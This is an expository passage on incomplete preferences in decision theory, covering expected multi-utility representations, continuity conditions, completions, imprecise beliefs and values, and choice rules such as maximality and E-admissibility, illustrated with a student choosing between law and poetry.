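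3. C is a convex cone, which means that adding two members of C gives another member. If X ≿ Y and X′ ≿ Y′, then independence implies that a mixture of X and X′ ranks at least as high as the same mixture of Y and X′. It also implies that this second mixture ranks at least as high as the same mixture of Y and Y′. By transitivity, the first mixture ranks at least as high as the last.
4. Because the preference relation is closed, C contains all its limits.
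5. Suppose that X ≿ Y does not hold. Then X − Y lies outside C. A standard theorem of geometry says that a flat surface through the origin separates any point outside a closed convex cone from the cone. The surface is given by a number u(o) for each outcome o. Weighting each member of C by these numbers gives a sum of at least zero, while weighting X − Y by them gives a negative sum.
6. These sums are differences in expected utility. So u gives every weakly preferred lottery at least as high an expected utility as its alternative, but gives X a lower expected utility than Y. Collecting one such function for every pair where weak preference fails produces the set U.

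Leonetti observes that proofs of many theorems of this type use this strategy, and that the technical difficulty is showing that the cone is closed.

The cone shows the difference between complete and incomplete preferences. For the student's three careers, every shift of probability corresponds to a direction in a plane, and her cone is a wedge in that plane. Along one edge, she moves probability from A to A+. Along the other, she moves probability from A to both other careers, with four parts going to A+ for every part going to B. She accepts every shift between these edges and rejects the opposite shifts. All other shifts are gaps in her preferences. If her preferences were complete, the wedge would widen to half the plane, and a single utility function would be enough to describe its boundary.

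The candy lover, who prefers two bars to one but accepts no chance of death for the second, shows why the theorem needs a continuity condition. Any set of functions that represented his preferences would have to give one bar at least as much expected utility as two bars with a chance of death, however small. As that chance approaches zero, the expected utility of the gamble approaches that of two bars, so every function would have to score one bar at least as high as two. He would then weakly prefer one bar, which contradicts his preference for two. Aryal constructs a similar cone without lotteries, from formal sums of trades between options. If there are finitely many options, this cone has finitely many edges and is therefore closed, so no continuity condition is needed.

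Leonetti also gives a representation that does not require transitivity. A relation over lotteries is reflexive and satisfies independence if and only if it can be represented by a family of sets of functions. Under this representation, X ≿ Y holds when each set in the family contains at least one function that scores X at least as high as Y. Suppose the family contains only the set {u₁, u₂}, and A+ is slightly better than A for writing too, with a score of 2.1. Then the student strictly prefers A+ to A, but she is indifferent between B and each law job. Her preferences are complete but her indifference is intransitive, as in the ranking that van Hees and colleagues discussed. If X instead had to score at least as high as Y on both functions, her preferences would be transitive but incomplete.

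### When two sets represent the same preferences

Preferences determine a set of utility functions less tightly than they determine a single expected utility function, which one can only rescale and shift. Without changing the preferences, one can rescale or shift each function in the set separately, and add sums of its functions with nonnegative weights or limits of such sums. Dubra and colleagues proved that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations extend both to the same larger set. That set contains every utility function (continuous, in their setting) that gives a weakly preferred lottery at least as high an expected utility as its alternative.

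For example, let U contain only u₁ and u₂, and let V contain all the averages f_w = wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂ with a weight w strictly between 0 and 1. V is infinite and shares no members with U, but the two sets represent the same preferences. If X scores at least as high as Y on u₁ and u₂, it does so on every average. Conversely, if X scores at least as high as Y on every average, it does so on u₁, the limit of f_w as w approaches 1, and on u₂, the limit as w approaches 0.

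The set {u₁, u₁ + u₂} looks more like U but represents different preferences. A and B both score 8 on the sum, and A scores higher on u₁, so with this set the student would prefer law to poetry. The operations can produce the sum from u₁ and u₂, but they cannot recover u₂ from u₁ and the sum, because that would require subtraction.

So we can infer little about the agent's psychology from the number of functions in a set. We cannot tell from the student's preferences whether she compares her options in two respects or considers a whole range of exchange rates between them.

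### Infinitely many outcomes

Dubra and colleagues asked whether their theorem would still hold for lotteries with finitely many possible results, drawn from an arbitrary set of outcomes. According to Leonetti, it holds if the set is finite or countably infinite, and fails for every uncountable set. The two results are compatible because Leonetti uses a weaker continuity axiom. It requires a preference to persist in the limit only if the lotteries' expected utilities converge for every possible utility function. Dubra and colleagues require it to persist whenever they converge for every continuous function, a condition that far more sequences of lotteries meet.

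McCarthy and colleagues use the dimension of the set of lotteries instead of the number of outcomes. With n outcomes, the dimension is n − 1. They assume independence and the mild form of continuity that Aumann thought too strong. These two axioms guarantee a representation if the dimension is countable. In every space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy both axioms but have no representation.

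Their counterexample, adapted from a construction by the mathematician Victor Klee, has one main change and uncountably many side changes. The agent accepts the main change when it comes with 1/n² of each of any n side changes, and she accepts combinations of such offers. She does not accept the main change alone.

No set of utility functions can represent these preferences, because any function that gives every offer a value of at least zero also gives the main change alone a value of at least zero. Since there are uncountably many side changes, there is a number M such that the function gives infinitely many of them values between −M and M. A package with n of these is worth at most n × M/n², or M/n. Every offer is worth at least zero, so the main change must be worth at least −M/n. This holds for every n, so the main change is worth at least zero. It would then be acceptable according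 to every function in the set, but the agent does not accept it.

McCarthy and colleagues give an additional axiom, countable domination, that is sufficient for a representation on spaces of uncountable dimension. A change from Y to X is an improvement if X ≿ Y. The axiom requires a countable list of improvements such that every other improvement is at most finitely many times larger than one on the list. This rules out preferences with too many improvements that are infinitely large relative to one another. All preferences on a space of countable dimension satisfy the axiom. The axiom is not necessary, because some preferences that violate it also have a representation. McCarthy and colleagues know of no non-trivial condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

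These failures occur only in very large spaces. Given the continuity condition, the expected multi-utility theorem applies to any agent whose lotteries involve only countably many outcomes and have finitely many possible results each.

### Two continuity conditions that force completeness

The choice of continuity condition also matters for agents with few outcomes. The student does not rank B against gambles on G (the best outcome) and W (the worst) that give G a chance from 50% to 80% inclusive, but she prefers every gamble with a chance of G above 80% to B. If her preference relation were closed, she would also have to weakly prefer the 80% gamble to B. So the theorem does not apply to her preferences as described.

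It applies if she ranks the two end points and keeps the gap between them. Two utility functions then represent her preferences. Both assign 1 to G, 0 to W, 0.6 to A and 0.62 to A+, but the first assigns 0.5 to B and the second assigns 0.8. The 80% gamble has a higher expected utility than B on the first function and the same expected utility on the second, so she strictly prefers the gamble. But she has no preference between B and a 79.99% gamble, so a tiny change to a gamble can remove a strict preference.

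A different continuity condition excludes that. It requires strict preferences to be open, which means that if X ≻ Y, then X′ ≻ Y for every X′ close enough to X, and X ≻ Y′ for every Y′ close enough to Y. It is tempting to impose both conditions, but they are jointly incompatible with the student's gap:

1. Let h be the lowest chance of G at which she weakly prefers the gamble to B. There is a lowest one because the relation is closed.
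2. She cannot strictly prefer this gamble to B. If she did, openness would make her strictly prefer gambles with slightly lower chances too. So she is indifferent between it and B.
3. Let l be the highest chance at which she weakly prefers B to the gamble. By the same reasoning, she is indifferent between that gamble and B.
4. By transitivity she is indifferent between the two gambles. Since she prefers a higher chance of G, h and l must be equal, and no gap remains.

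David Schmeidler proved the general result in 1971. As Alcantud and colleagues state it, a reflexive and transitive relation on a connected space (one that does not divide into two separate open parts) is complete if it contains at least one strict preference and satisfies both continuity conditions. Juan Dubra later proved a counterpart for lottery preferences that satisfy independence. Similarly, McCarthy and colleagues note that in their framework, preferences that satisfy both kinds of continuity either are complete or include no strict preferences.

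These theorems are a weak argument for completeness, although both conditions seem innocuous. They seem so partly because they are equivalent for complete preferences. If an agent's preferences are complete, she weakly prefers an option to Y exactly when she does not strictly prefer Y to it, so the set of options she weakly prefers to Y is closed if and only if the set of options to which she strictly prefers Y is open. With gaps, the conditions are separate requirements, and accepting one gives no reason to accept the other. The student also has to give up little, since the conditions conflict only over the two gambles at the ends of her gap.

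Theorists have developed both options. Dubra and colleagues keep weak preference closed. *Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations* (Evren, 2014) characterises preferences that have a compact set of continuous expected utility functions, each of which preserves both strict preferences and indifferences. Here the student strictly prefers X to Y exactly when every function gives X a strictly higher expected utility. Under this rule, the two functions that give B utilities of 0.5 and 0.8 reproduce her original figures, including the gaps at 50% and 80%.

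A third response is to change the definition of weak preference. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, attribute the new definition to earlier work by Karni. They take strict preference as basic, and say that an agent weakly prefers X to Y if every option she strictly prefers to X is also one she strictly prefers to Y. On this definition, weak preferences can satisfy both continuity conditions and still be incomplete. The student weakly prefers the 80% gamble to B, but she neither strictly prefers it nor is indifferent. Step 2 of the argument fails because it assumes that a weak preference must be one or the other. This response avoids the theorem but makes the theory more complicated, adding a relation outside the four usual cases.

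The conflict also limits finite sets. Alcantud and colleagues use Schmeidler's theorem to prove that on a connected space, a finite set of continuous functions that are all order-preserving can represent only complete preferences, provided there is some strict preference. The student's set {u₁, u₂} is finite and its functions are continuous, so at least one of them must fail to preserve her strict preferences over lotteries, and in fact both do. The function u₂ gives A+ the same value as A, and u₁ gives A the same value as a lottery with an 80% chance of A+ and a 20% chance of B, though she strictly prefers both A+ and the lottery to A. The averages in V are all order-preserving, and there are infinitely many of them.

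### Completions

A completion of an agent's preferences is a complete ranking that keeps every strict preference and every indifference. For each pair of options the agent leaves unranked, the completion adds either a strict preference in one direction or indifference.

Every reflexive and transitive relation has a completion, by a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930. If X and Y are unranked, one can add X ≻ Y. Transitivity then requires placing everything at least as good as X above everything that Y is at least as good as. This cannot reverse an existing strict preference V ≻ W, because that would require W ≿ X and Y ≿ V, and the agent would then already have strictly preferred Y to X. Repeating this step ranks every pair, although with infinitely many unranked pairs the proof needs the axiom of choice or something close to it. Since one could instead have added Y ≻ X, the agent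 weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every completion ranks X at least as high as Y.

For lotteries, one would like completions that also satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. An expected utility function that produces a completion gives every weakly preferred lottery at least as high a score as its alternative, so it belongs to the largest set that represents the preferences. However, a member of that set produces a completion only if it is order-preserving. The student's completions over lotteries therefore come from the averages f_w with w strictly between 0 and 1. Each average corresponds to a fixed rate of exchange between income and writing, and it ranks the three careers in one of five ways.

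| Weight w on income | Ranking |
|---|---|
| below 4/9 | B ≻ A+ ≻ A |
| exactly 4/9 | B ~ A+ ≻ A |
| between 4/9 and 1/2 | A+ ≻ B ≻ A |
| exactly 1/2 | A+ ≻ A ~ B |
| above 1/2 | A+ ≻ A ≻ B |

Evren notes that the theorem of Dubra and colleagues typically delivers some functions, such as u₁ and u₂, that do not respect strict preferences. But under the same assumptions, Dubra and colleagues proved that at least one order-preserving expected utility function exists, and Gorno later used this to construct a representing set in which every function is order-preserving. An agent's preferences are therefore exactly those that all her expected utility completions have in common.

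In the more general framework of McCarthy and colleagues, the same is true whenever the dimension is countable and a representation exists. In every space of uncountable dimension, some preferences have a representation but no order-preserving function. Szpilrajn's method can still complete these preferences, but no expected utility function can do so without discarding some strict preference.

The same set of completions can describe an agent with incomplete preferences or one whose preferences are complete but indeterminate, so the representation theorems do not determine which kind of agent the student is.

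## Imprecise values and imprecise beliefs

A single utility function assigns one number to each option. The student uses two functions, which give law a 6 for income and a 2 for writing. Law's value is imprecise because no single number represents it. We can model an imprecise value with an interval or with the whole set of utility functions. Intervals are simpler, but they discard information on which some of the student's clearest preferences depend.

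### Intervals and sets of functions

Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, give conditions under which intervals represent an agent's preferences over lotteries. The basic formula appears in their working paper *How vague can one be?* (2004). Each option X has a utility u(X) and a nonnegative "vagueness" σ(X), and the agent strictly prefers X to Y if and only if u(X) > u(Y) + σ(Y). So the interval for X runs from u(X) to u(X) + σ(X), and she strictly prefers X to Y when X's whole interval lies above Y's.

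The natural interval for each of the student's careers runs from its lowest score to its highest.

| Option | u₁ (income) | u₂ (writing) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (law) | 6 | 2 | [2, 6] |
| A+ (law, better paid) | 7 | 2 | [2, 7] |
| B (poetry) | 2 | 6 | [2, 6] |

Every function scores A+ at least as high as A, and u₁ scores it higher, so the student strictly prefers A+. The interval model leaves the two law jobs unranked because their intervals overlap. An interval records the lowest and highest scores but not which function gives which score. Similarly, suppose we know only that two sisters are both between thirty and forty and that Anna is the older one. Their age ranges are identical, so the ranges alone don't show that Anna is older.

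Different intervals would work for these three careers, for example [0, 1] for A, [2, 3] for A+ and [0, 3] for B. But no intervals work if poetry also has an improved version. Let B+ be poetry with a small prize, which the student prefers to B but does not rank against either law job. Since she prefers A+ to A, the bottom of A+'s interval must lie above the top of A's. Since she doesn't prefer B+ to A, the top of A's interval must be at least as high as the bottom of B+'s, which must lie above the top of B's because she prefers B+ to B. So the bottom of A+'s interval lies above the top of B's, and the model wrongly implies that she prefers A+ to B. Peter Fishburn proved that intervals can represent a strict preference relation over countably many options if and only if X ≻ Y and V ≻ W always imply that X ≻ W or V ≻ Y. An agent violates this condition if she does not rank two options and still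 does not rank them when either one is slightly improved.

The interval model can fail to rank lotteries that should be ranked, even if only one option has an imprecise value. In the student's invented gambles, the two utility functions assign B values of 0.5 and 0.8, and both assign the best outcome, G, a value of 1. A lottery with a 99% chance of B and a 1% chance of G therefore has values of 0.505 and 0.802. Its interval overlaps B's, so the interval model doesn't rank the lottery against B. But the student prefers G to B, so by independence she must prefer the lottery to B, and both utility functions rank it higher.

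In their argument for intervals, Manzini and Mariotti treat a gap as a wish to postpone the choice. In the 2004 paper, they assume that an agent leaves X and Y unranked if and only if she would rather keep both open than take either now. They also assume that if she prefers X to Y and V to W, she would rather keep X and V open than Y and W. The student would then rather keep A+ and B open than take A+, and rather keep B+ and A open than take B+. It follows that she would rather keep all four careers open than just A+ and B+. But A and B are inferior versions of A+ and B+, and Manzini and Mariotti also assume that dominated options add nothing. They conclude that rational preferences cannot have this pattern.

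One could instead doubt the assumption about postponement. Manzini and Mariotti find it compelling if preferences are patterns in what an agent chooses, but not if they are mental attitudes. Their example is a man planning a first date who cannot decide between a cheap dinner and an expensive one. He may still prefer settling on either to leaving the choice open, because worrying about dinner would spoil the film.

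They also have a more permissive model, in which the vagueness σ(X, Y) depends on both options. It can represent any strict preferences without cycles, including all of the student's, but σ then gives little information beyond which pairs are unranked. When there are finitely many options, σ needs only two values, which they interpret as "confused" and "not confused".

### Gaps that come from belief

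The student can also have a gap in her preferences because she has no definite probability for something, even if she knows exactly how much she values each outcome. Economists call this ambiguity. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, state a rule that the economist Truman Bewley proposed for such situations. The agent has one utility function u and a set P of probability distributions over the possible states of the world. She weakly prefers X to Y if and only if the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every distribution in P.

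Suppose the student thinks the chance p of her first book finding a publisher is somewhere from 40% to 70%. She can bet on it, winning 10 units of utility if it does and losing 10 if it doesn't. The expected utility is 20p − 10, which ranges from −2 to 4, so she has a gap between betting and not betting. Adding 1 unit to both outcomes changes the range to −1 to 5, and the gap remains. If she would instead win 10 units or lose only 5, the range is 1 to 5.5, and she prefers to bet. Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, report choices in experiments that fit Bewley's rule but no model with complete preferences.

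In the opposite case, the agent has one probability distribution and many utility functions. If the student is sure that p is 50%, an offer of law if the book finds a publisher and poetry if it doesn't is a coin flip between A and B, and the theorem about expected multi-utility applies. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) calls stochastic dominance an extreme version of this case. We know only how the agent orders the outcomes, so X ranks at least as high as Y only if every utility function with that order gives X at least as much expected utility as Y. Nau points out in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006) that the mathematics is the same as for Bewley's rule, with the roles of probabilities and utilities reversed.

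The two cases differ in where the gaps appear. An agent with one utility function ranks all certain outcomes, so her gaps concern only options whose results depend on uncertain events. We can find the limits of her beliefs by letting her choose between winning a prize if an event happens and winning the same prize with a known probability. The student prefers the known probability when it is above 70%, prefers the bet on the book when the known probability is below 40%, and is undecided in between. An agent with one probability distribution always ranks two such offers, but she may leave certain outcomes unranked, as the student does with law and poetry.

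Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call imprecise beliefs "indecisiveness in beliefs" and imprecise values "indecisiveness in tastes". They use the framework of Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which an option, called an act, assigns a lottery with known probabilities to each state of the world. They axiomatise preferences that come from one distribution and many utility functions. They also show that, given independence and continuity, a single condition of partial completeness characterises both this model and the one with many distributions and one utility function. An agent who satisfies the condition may be undecided about probabilities or about values, but not both, so the student probably violates it. Karni and Vierø cover people who are undecided about both by measuring the incompleteness of beliefs and of tastes separately.

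The separation assumes that an outcome has the same value in every state, and preferences cannot test this assumption. Suppose the student is certain that p is 50% but undecided about whether a unit of winnings matters more to her if the book succeeds. If the value she puts on a unit won after success ranges from 2/3 to 7/3 of a unit won after failure, she ranks every bet as she would if her values were constant and her probability ranged from 40% to 70%, because 2/3 and 7/3 are the odds for those two probabilities. Nau notes that, in general, state-dependent scales of utility have exactly the same effects as beliefs. Whether a gap is about belief or taste is therefore partly a matter of convention.

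### Sets of probability–utility pairs

Representing an agent whose beliefs and values are both imprecise requires a set of pairs (p, u), each consisting of a probability distribution p and a utility function u. She weakly prefers X to Y if and only if X has at least as high an expected utility as Y on every pair.

Such sets have a strange shape. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) consider two people who each maximise expected utility but differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. Suppose they are the student's parents, choosing between two gambles whose prizes are a long holiday (worth 1 to both), a weekend away and nothing (worth 0 to both). Gamble X starts with a coin toss. Heads gives the weekend if the book finds a publisher, and tails gives a 3% chance of the holiday. Gamble Y gives an 18% chance of the weekend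 whether or not the book finds a publisher.

| | Chance of publication | Value of the weekend | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Father | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Someone halfway between them | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.045 |

Two people can both prefer X to Y even though someone whose probabilities and utilities are averages of theirs prefers Y. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but rank at least one pair of prizes in the same order, the only probability–utility pairs that respect every strict preference they share are their own two.

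The parents can average their expected utilities instead of their opinions, and the average respects everything they agree on. But it does not come from any probability–utility pair, because the averaged function gives publication a 20% chance and values the weekend at 0.325 if the book finds a publisher and about 0.23 if it doesn't. A set of pairs is therefore usually not convex, meaning that it lacks some averages of its members, and the proof by separating surfaces that worked for lotteries cannot be applied directly. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead extended the agent's incomplete ranking step by step, using a modified version of Szpilrajn's method. Under their axioms, a set of pairs represents the agent's strict preferences, but the utilities are only almost independent of the state. With high probability, a lottery's value varies across states by at most an arbitrarily small amount.

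Nau can still use separating surfaces because he starts with functions whose values may depend on the state, and averages of these are functions of the same kind. The standard axioms without completeness yield a convex set of them. To return to pairs, he needs a further axiom, state-independence. In its usual version, if an agent prefers one lottery to another given some event that she thinks has a positive probability, she must prefer it given any other event too. This is enough when preferences are complete. But an agent with many gaps in her preferences may have few preferences of that kind for the axiom to apply to, and Nau proves that it guarantees only that the set contains at least one pair.

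In his example, every pair consistent with the agent's preferences gives a certain act an expected utility of at least 0.564, but the usual axioms establish a lower bound of only 0.5. Nau therefore strengthens state-independence so that it also covers lotteries that appear as parts of larger comparisons. Applying the stronger axiom once raises the bound to 0.54, and further applications bring it closer to 0.564. He proves that preferences satisfying the stronger axiom can be represented by pairs alone. Seidenfeld has suggested instead attributing a preference to the agent whenever the opposite preference would violate the axioms.

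Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, finds the same weakness in a version of the framework for quantum measurements. Suppose one function ranks law above poetry if the book succeeds and below it if the book fails, while the other does the reverse. Because the functions disagree in both states, the agent leaves law and poetry unranked in both. Her preferences therefore look independent of the state, although neither function is.

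Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, gave two axiomatisations of preferences with many probabilities and many utilities, starting from strict preference. Riella (2015), in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty*, did the same starting from weak preference. *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences*, an earlier working paper by Galaabaatar and Karni, includes Bewley's rule and the rule with one distribution and many utilities as special cases. The philosopher Richard Bradley also uses sets of pairs in his imprecise Bayesianism, to describe a person who has not made up her mind about everything.

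### Agreement of all probabilities or of some

Bewley's rule requires a preference to hold under all of an agent's probability distributions. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied the opposite rule, under which she weakly prefers X to Y if at least one distribution in her set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. They call such preferences justifiable, because she can support each one with a plausible belief.

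For the student's bet, the distribution with p = 70% justifies betting and the one with p = 40% justifies not betting, so she counts as indifferent. She also counts as indifferent between not betting and the bet with 1 unit added, although she prefers the improved bet to the original. Justifiable preferences are always complete, but they can violate transitivity. The rule makes her indifferent between any two options that Bewley's rule leaves unranked, much as the complete ranking in the small-improvement argument made the student indifferent between poetry and each law job.

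Some of the resulting violations of transitivity are worse than intransitive indifference. The student weakly prefers nothing to the bet, because the bet is worth at most 0 if p is 40%. She weakly prefers the bet to a sure gain of 3 units, because the bet is worth 4 if p is 70%. If her preferences were transitive, she would also weakly prefer nothing to a sure gain of 3.

Nakamura and Yanagita study rules that lie between these two. In their model, an agent has several "selves", each with its own set of distributions, and she weakly prefers X to Y if at least one self finds X at least as good on all of its distributions. The selves can also be read as experts she consults. Such preferences need not be complete or transitive. The paper characterises those that satisfy completeness, a weakened form of transitivity, or both. The weakened form requires that if she weakly prefers a sure prospect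 to an act, and that act to a second sure prospect, she weakly prefers the first sure prospect to the second. This excludes the violation just described.

Their results combine the original test, that some self finds X at least as good on all its distributions, with a reversed test, that every self finds X at least as good on some of its distributions. Preferences in this class are complete if and only if the agent can be described as weakly preferring X whenever X passes at least one test. They satisfy weak transitivity if and only if she can be described as weakly preferring X only when X passes both. To satisfy both axioms, she must average the gains measured by the two tests. With a single self, the results are easy to calculate.

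| Rule with one set of probabilities | Weakly prefers X to Y if | Bet against no bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley | the lowest expected gain is at least 0 | −2, so unranked |
| Justifiable | the highest expected gain is at least 0 | 4, and 2 for the opposite choice, so indifferent |
| Average | the lowest and highest gains average at least 0 | 1, so she bets |

The average rule gives every act a definite value in terms of sure prospects, but full transitivity can still fail between acts. Suppose an agent has no idea which of three states will occur, so every probability distribution over them is in her set. X is 1 unit better than Y in the first state and 1 unit worse in the other two. Y is 1 unit better than Z in the second state and 1 unit worse in the other two. In both comparisons, the highest and lowest expected differences average 0, so she ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as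 high as Z. But X equals Z in the first two states and is 2 units worse in the third, so the average is −1 and she strictly prefers Z to X. Completeness and the weakened transitivity therefore do not guarantee a single ranking from best to worst.

### A committee, an unsettled mind or a record

Each member of a representing set could stand for a person on a committee or for one way a single person might make up her mind, or the set could just be a device for recording a partial ranking.

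The committee reading is natural when the decision maker really is a committee. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (Rudloff and Ulus, 2020) uses a committee as a simple example of a decision maker who cannot compare outcomes. But members can agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose two trustees of the student's college fund consider a contract that makes her a poet if her book finds a publisher and a lawyer if it doesn't. Compared with no contract, the first trustee values poetry at +10 and law at −10, and thinks publication is 80% likely. The second values poetry at −10 and law at +10, and thinks publication is 20% likely. Each expects a gain of 6, so both want the contract. But if they agreed on a probability, whatever it was, one trustee's expected gain would equal the other's expected loss.

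Economists call this spurious unanimity. If the set contains only the two trustees' own pairs, it implies a strict preference for the contract. If it also combines each trustee's tastes with the other's beliefs, it contains pairs on which the contract is worth −6, and the contract is unranked. Nau thinks that pairing probabilities and utilities arbitrarily lacks a compelling axiomatic basis, though he grants that it arises naturally when analysts assess the two separately. For groups, one reason to do it is that it prevents the group's ranking from relying on agreements that exist only because disagreements about tastes and beliefs cancel out.

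*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a principle of following unanimous preferences conflicts with respecting everyone's tastes, even if everyone has the same imprecise beliefs, represented by a set of probability distributions. A weaker principle, which does not require following spurious agreement, leads to rules under which society keeps every combination of plausible distributions. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) studies people who find some distributions more plausible than others. Roughly, a planner who follows unanimous preferences has to ignore someone unless some distribution is most plausible to everyone. So a committee that ranks policies by unanimity may still have no acceptable way to use that ranking to choose a single policy.

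For one person, it is more natural to read each pair as a way she could settle her opinions, as Bradley does. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, gives a reason why her opinions might be settled enough for one decision but not for another. In his theory, a preference is indeterminate if and only if the agent's confidence in the relevant beliefs does not match the stakes. The student might think publication is more likely than not, and be confident enough in this to bet a coffee on publication but not a year's income. With a fixed set of probabilities, multiplying all the gains and losses by a thousand would make no difference.

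Still, we cannot tell from the student's preferences which ways of settling them are open to her, because {u₁, u₂} and the set of all averages strictly between them represent the same preferences. Together with Nau's point that beliefs and state-dependent values can have the same effects, this favours treating the set as a record of her partial ranking, so that any set that reproduces the ranking will do.

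The record reading is sufficient if we only want to know how an agent compares options two at a time. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane consider an agent who may choose an option exactly when it maximises expected utility for some pair of probability and utility functions in her set. They show that, under this rule, any two different sets of probabilities lead to different choices in some decision problem. The same can happen with utilities. Suppose the student could also take a job that scores 4.5 for both income and writing. It would be best on the equal-weight average but not on u₁ or u₂. The two sets agree on every pair of careers, but under this rule only the set of averages would permit her to take the mixed job.

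## Maximal options and the rules for choosing among them

An agent with complete preferences can choose from any finite menu by taking an option she ranks at least as high as every other. The student may have no such option. Suppose she receives three job offers and again scores them for income and for the rewards of writing.

| Option | u₁ (income) | u₂ (writing) |
|---|---|---|
| L (corporate law) | 10 | 0 |
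| P (poetry) | 0 | 10 |
| J (journalism) | 4 | 4 |

As before, she weakly prefers one option to another exactly when it scores at least as high on both functions. For any two offers, each scores higher than the other on one function, so she has a preference gap between them.

### Optimal and maximal options

An option is optimal in a menu if the agent weakly prefers it to every option in the menu. It is maximal if she does not strictly prefer any option in the menu to it. None of the student's three offers is optimal, but all of them are maximal.

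If she could accept only an optimal offer, she would have to refuse all three, even if she preferred each of them to unemployment. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that an agent may have to choose even if she has not finished judging her options, which he calls "decisional inescapability". The proverbial ass that starves between two haystacks may be unable to rank them. Both haystacks are maximal and starving is not, so an ass that required only a maximal option would eat.

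Every optimal option is maximal, because an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y does not strictly prefer Y to X. If her preferences are complete, every maximal option is also optimal. Given transitivity, the optimal and maximal options are also the same in any menu that contains at least one optimal option. Suppose that X is optimal and Y is maximal. She ranks X at least as high as Y because X is optimal, and she does not strictly prefer X to Y because Y is maximal. She is therefore indifferent between them, and by transitivity Y is optimal too.

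Every finite menu has a maximal option if the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles. She can start with any option and keep moving to one she strictly prefers. Without cycles, she never returns to an earlier option, so she eventually stops, and the option where she stops is maximal. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, explains that every finite menu has an optimal option if and only if preferences are complete and free of such cycles. A single gap breaks this condition, since two unranked options form a menu with no optimal option. Infinite menus can lack maximal options even when preferences have no gaps. If the student could name any salary below $100,000, each one would be worse than some higher one.

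Maximising an order-preserving function also yields a maximal option, which Evren describes as the main merit of the single function Aumann sought. But maximising one function usually yields only some of the maximal options. The sum u₁ + u₂ is 10 for both L and P and 8 for J, so a student who maximises it would never choose journalism.

### Options that are best at some exchange rate

No other fixed rate of exchange between income and writing would lead her to choose J either. Under the weighted average f_w = wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂, with w strictly between 0 and 1, L scores 10w, P scores 10(1 − w) and J scores 4. J does at least as well as L only if w is at most 0.4, and at least as well as P only if w is at least 0.6. No weight satisfies both conditions.

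The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an agent may choose an option only if it is best according to at least one function in her set, or at least one probability distribution if her beliefs are imprecise. He called such options E-admissible, with "E" for expectation. L and P are E-admissible and J is not. If every function in the set is order-preserving, every E-admissible option is maximal, but a maximal option such as J need not be E-admissible.

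The student might defend J by saying that she prefers nothing on the menu to it, but this defence fails if she can also toss a fair coin to decide between L and P. The toss has an expected score of 5 on both functions, so she strictly prefers it to J, and J is no longer maximal. Any lottery between L and P that gives L a chance from 40% to 60% has the same effect.

The student's preference for the coin already takes into account that it always leaves her with an extreme career, because the scores are expected utilities and so reflect how she compares each job with gambles. On the income function, J is as good as a 40% chance of L and a 60% chance of P. On the writing function, it is as good as a 40% chance of P and a 60% chance of L. A fair coin is better than each of these gambles on the corresponding function. If she valued balance more, J would score higher, and if it scored 5 or more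 on both functions, she would no longer prefer the coin to it. The mixed job that scored 4.5 in the earlier example was E-admissible because a coin toss between the alternatives, A and B, was worth only 4 on each function.

In an example by Evren, modelled on one by Klaus Nehring, an academic has to book a restaurant for a guest whose tastes he doesn't know. He can choose a good vegetarian restaurant, a good steakhouse, or a place that serves both kinds of food less well. He cannot rank any two of them, but he prefers choosing at random between the two good restaurants to booking the third.

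### Scalarisation

Evren proves a general result that covers the coin example. Suppose that X ≻ Y exactly when every function in a compact set U gives X a higher expected utility, and that the menu is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its lotteries. Then a lottery is maximal in the menu if and only if it maximises some average of the functions in U. Reducing a problem with many functions to problems with one function at a time is called scalarisation.

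A lottery that maximises an average must be maximal, because a strictly preferred lottery would score higher on every function and therefore on the average. The converse is harder to prove, and the argument for two functions is as follows.

1. Let X be maximal. For each lottery Y on the menu, plot the gains from exchanging X for Y, with the gain on u₁ as one coordinate and the gain on u₂ as the other.
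2. The menu is convex, and the expected utility of a mixture is the same mixture of expected utilities. So the plotted points form a convex set.
3. No point has two positive coordinates, because the agent would then strictly prefer Y to X.
4. A straight line through the origin therefore separates the plotted points from the region where both coordinates are positive. This line consists of the points where w times the first gain plus (1 − w) times the second equals zero, for some w from 0 to 1.
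5. All the plotted points lie on this line or on its lower side, so no lottery on the menu scores higher than X on wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂.

Without the coin, the student's menu fails the second step. The gains from exchanging J for L are (6, −4), and the gains from exchanging J for P are (−4, 6). Neither point has two positive coordinates, but their midpoint (1, 1) does.

Yuval Heller proposed a stricter standard for menus that are not convex. An agent may choose an option only if it would still be maximal if every lottery over the menu were also available. Evren shows that, if U is convex, the options that meet this standard are exactly the E-admissible ones, those that are best according to some function in U. The same holds in games. Suppose an equilibrium requires that no player strictly prefer any other action, or any randomisation over actions, given what the others do. The equilibria are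 then those of the games in which each player maximises one function from her own set.

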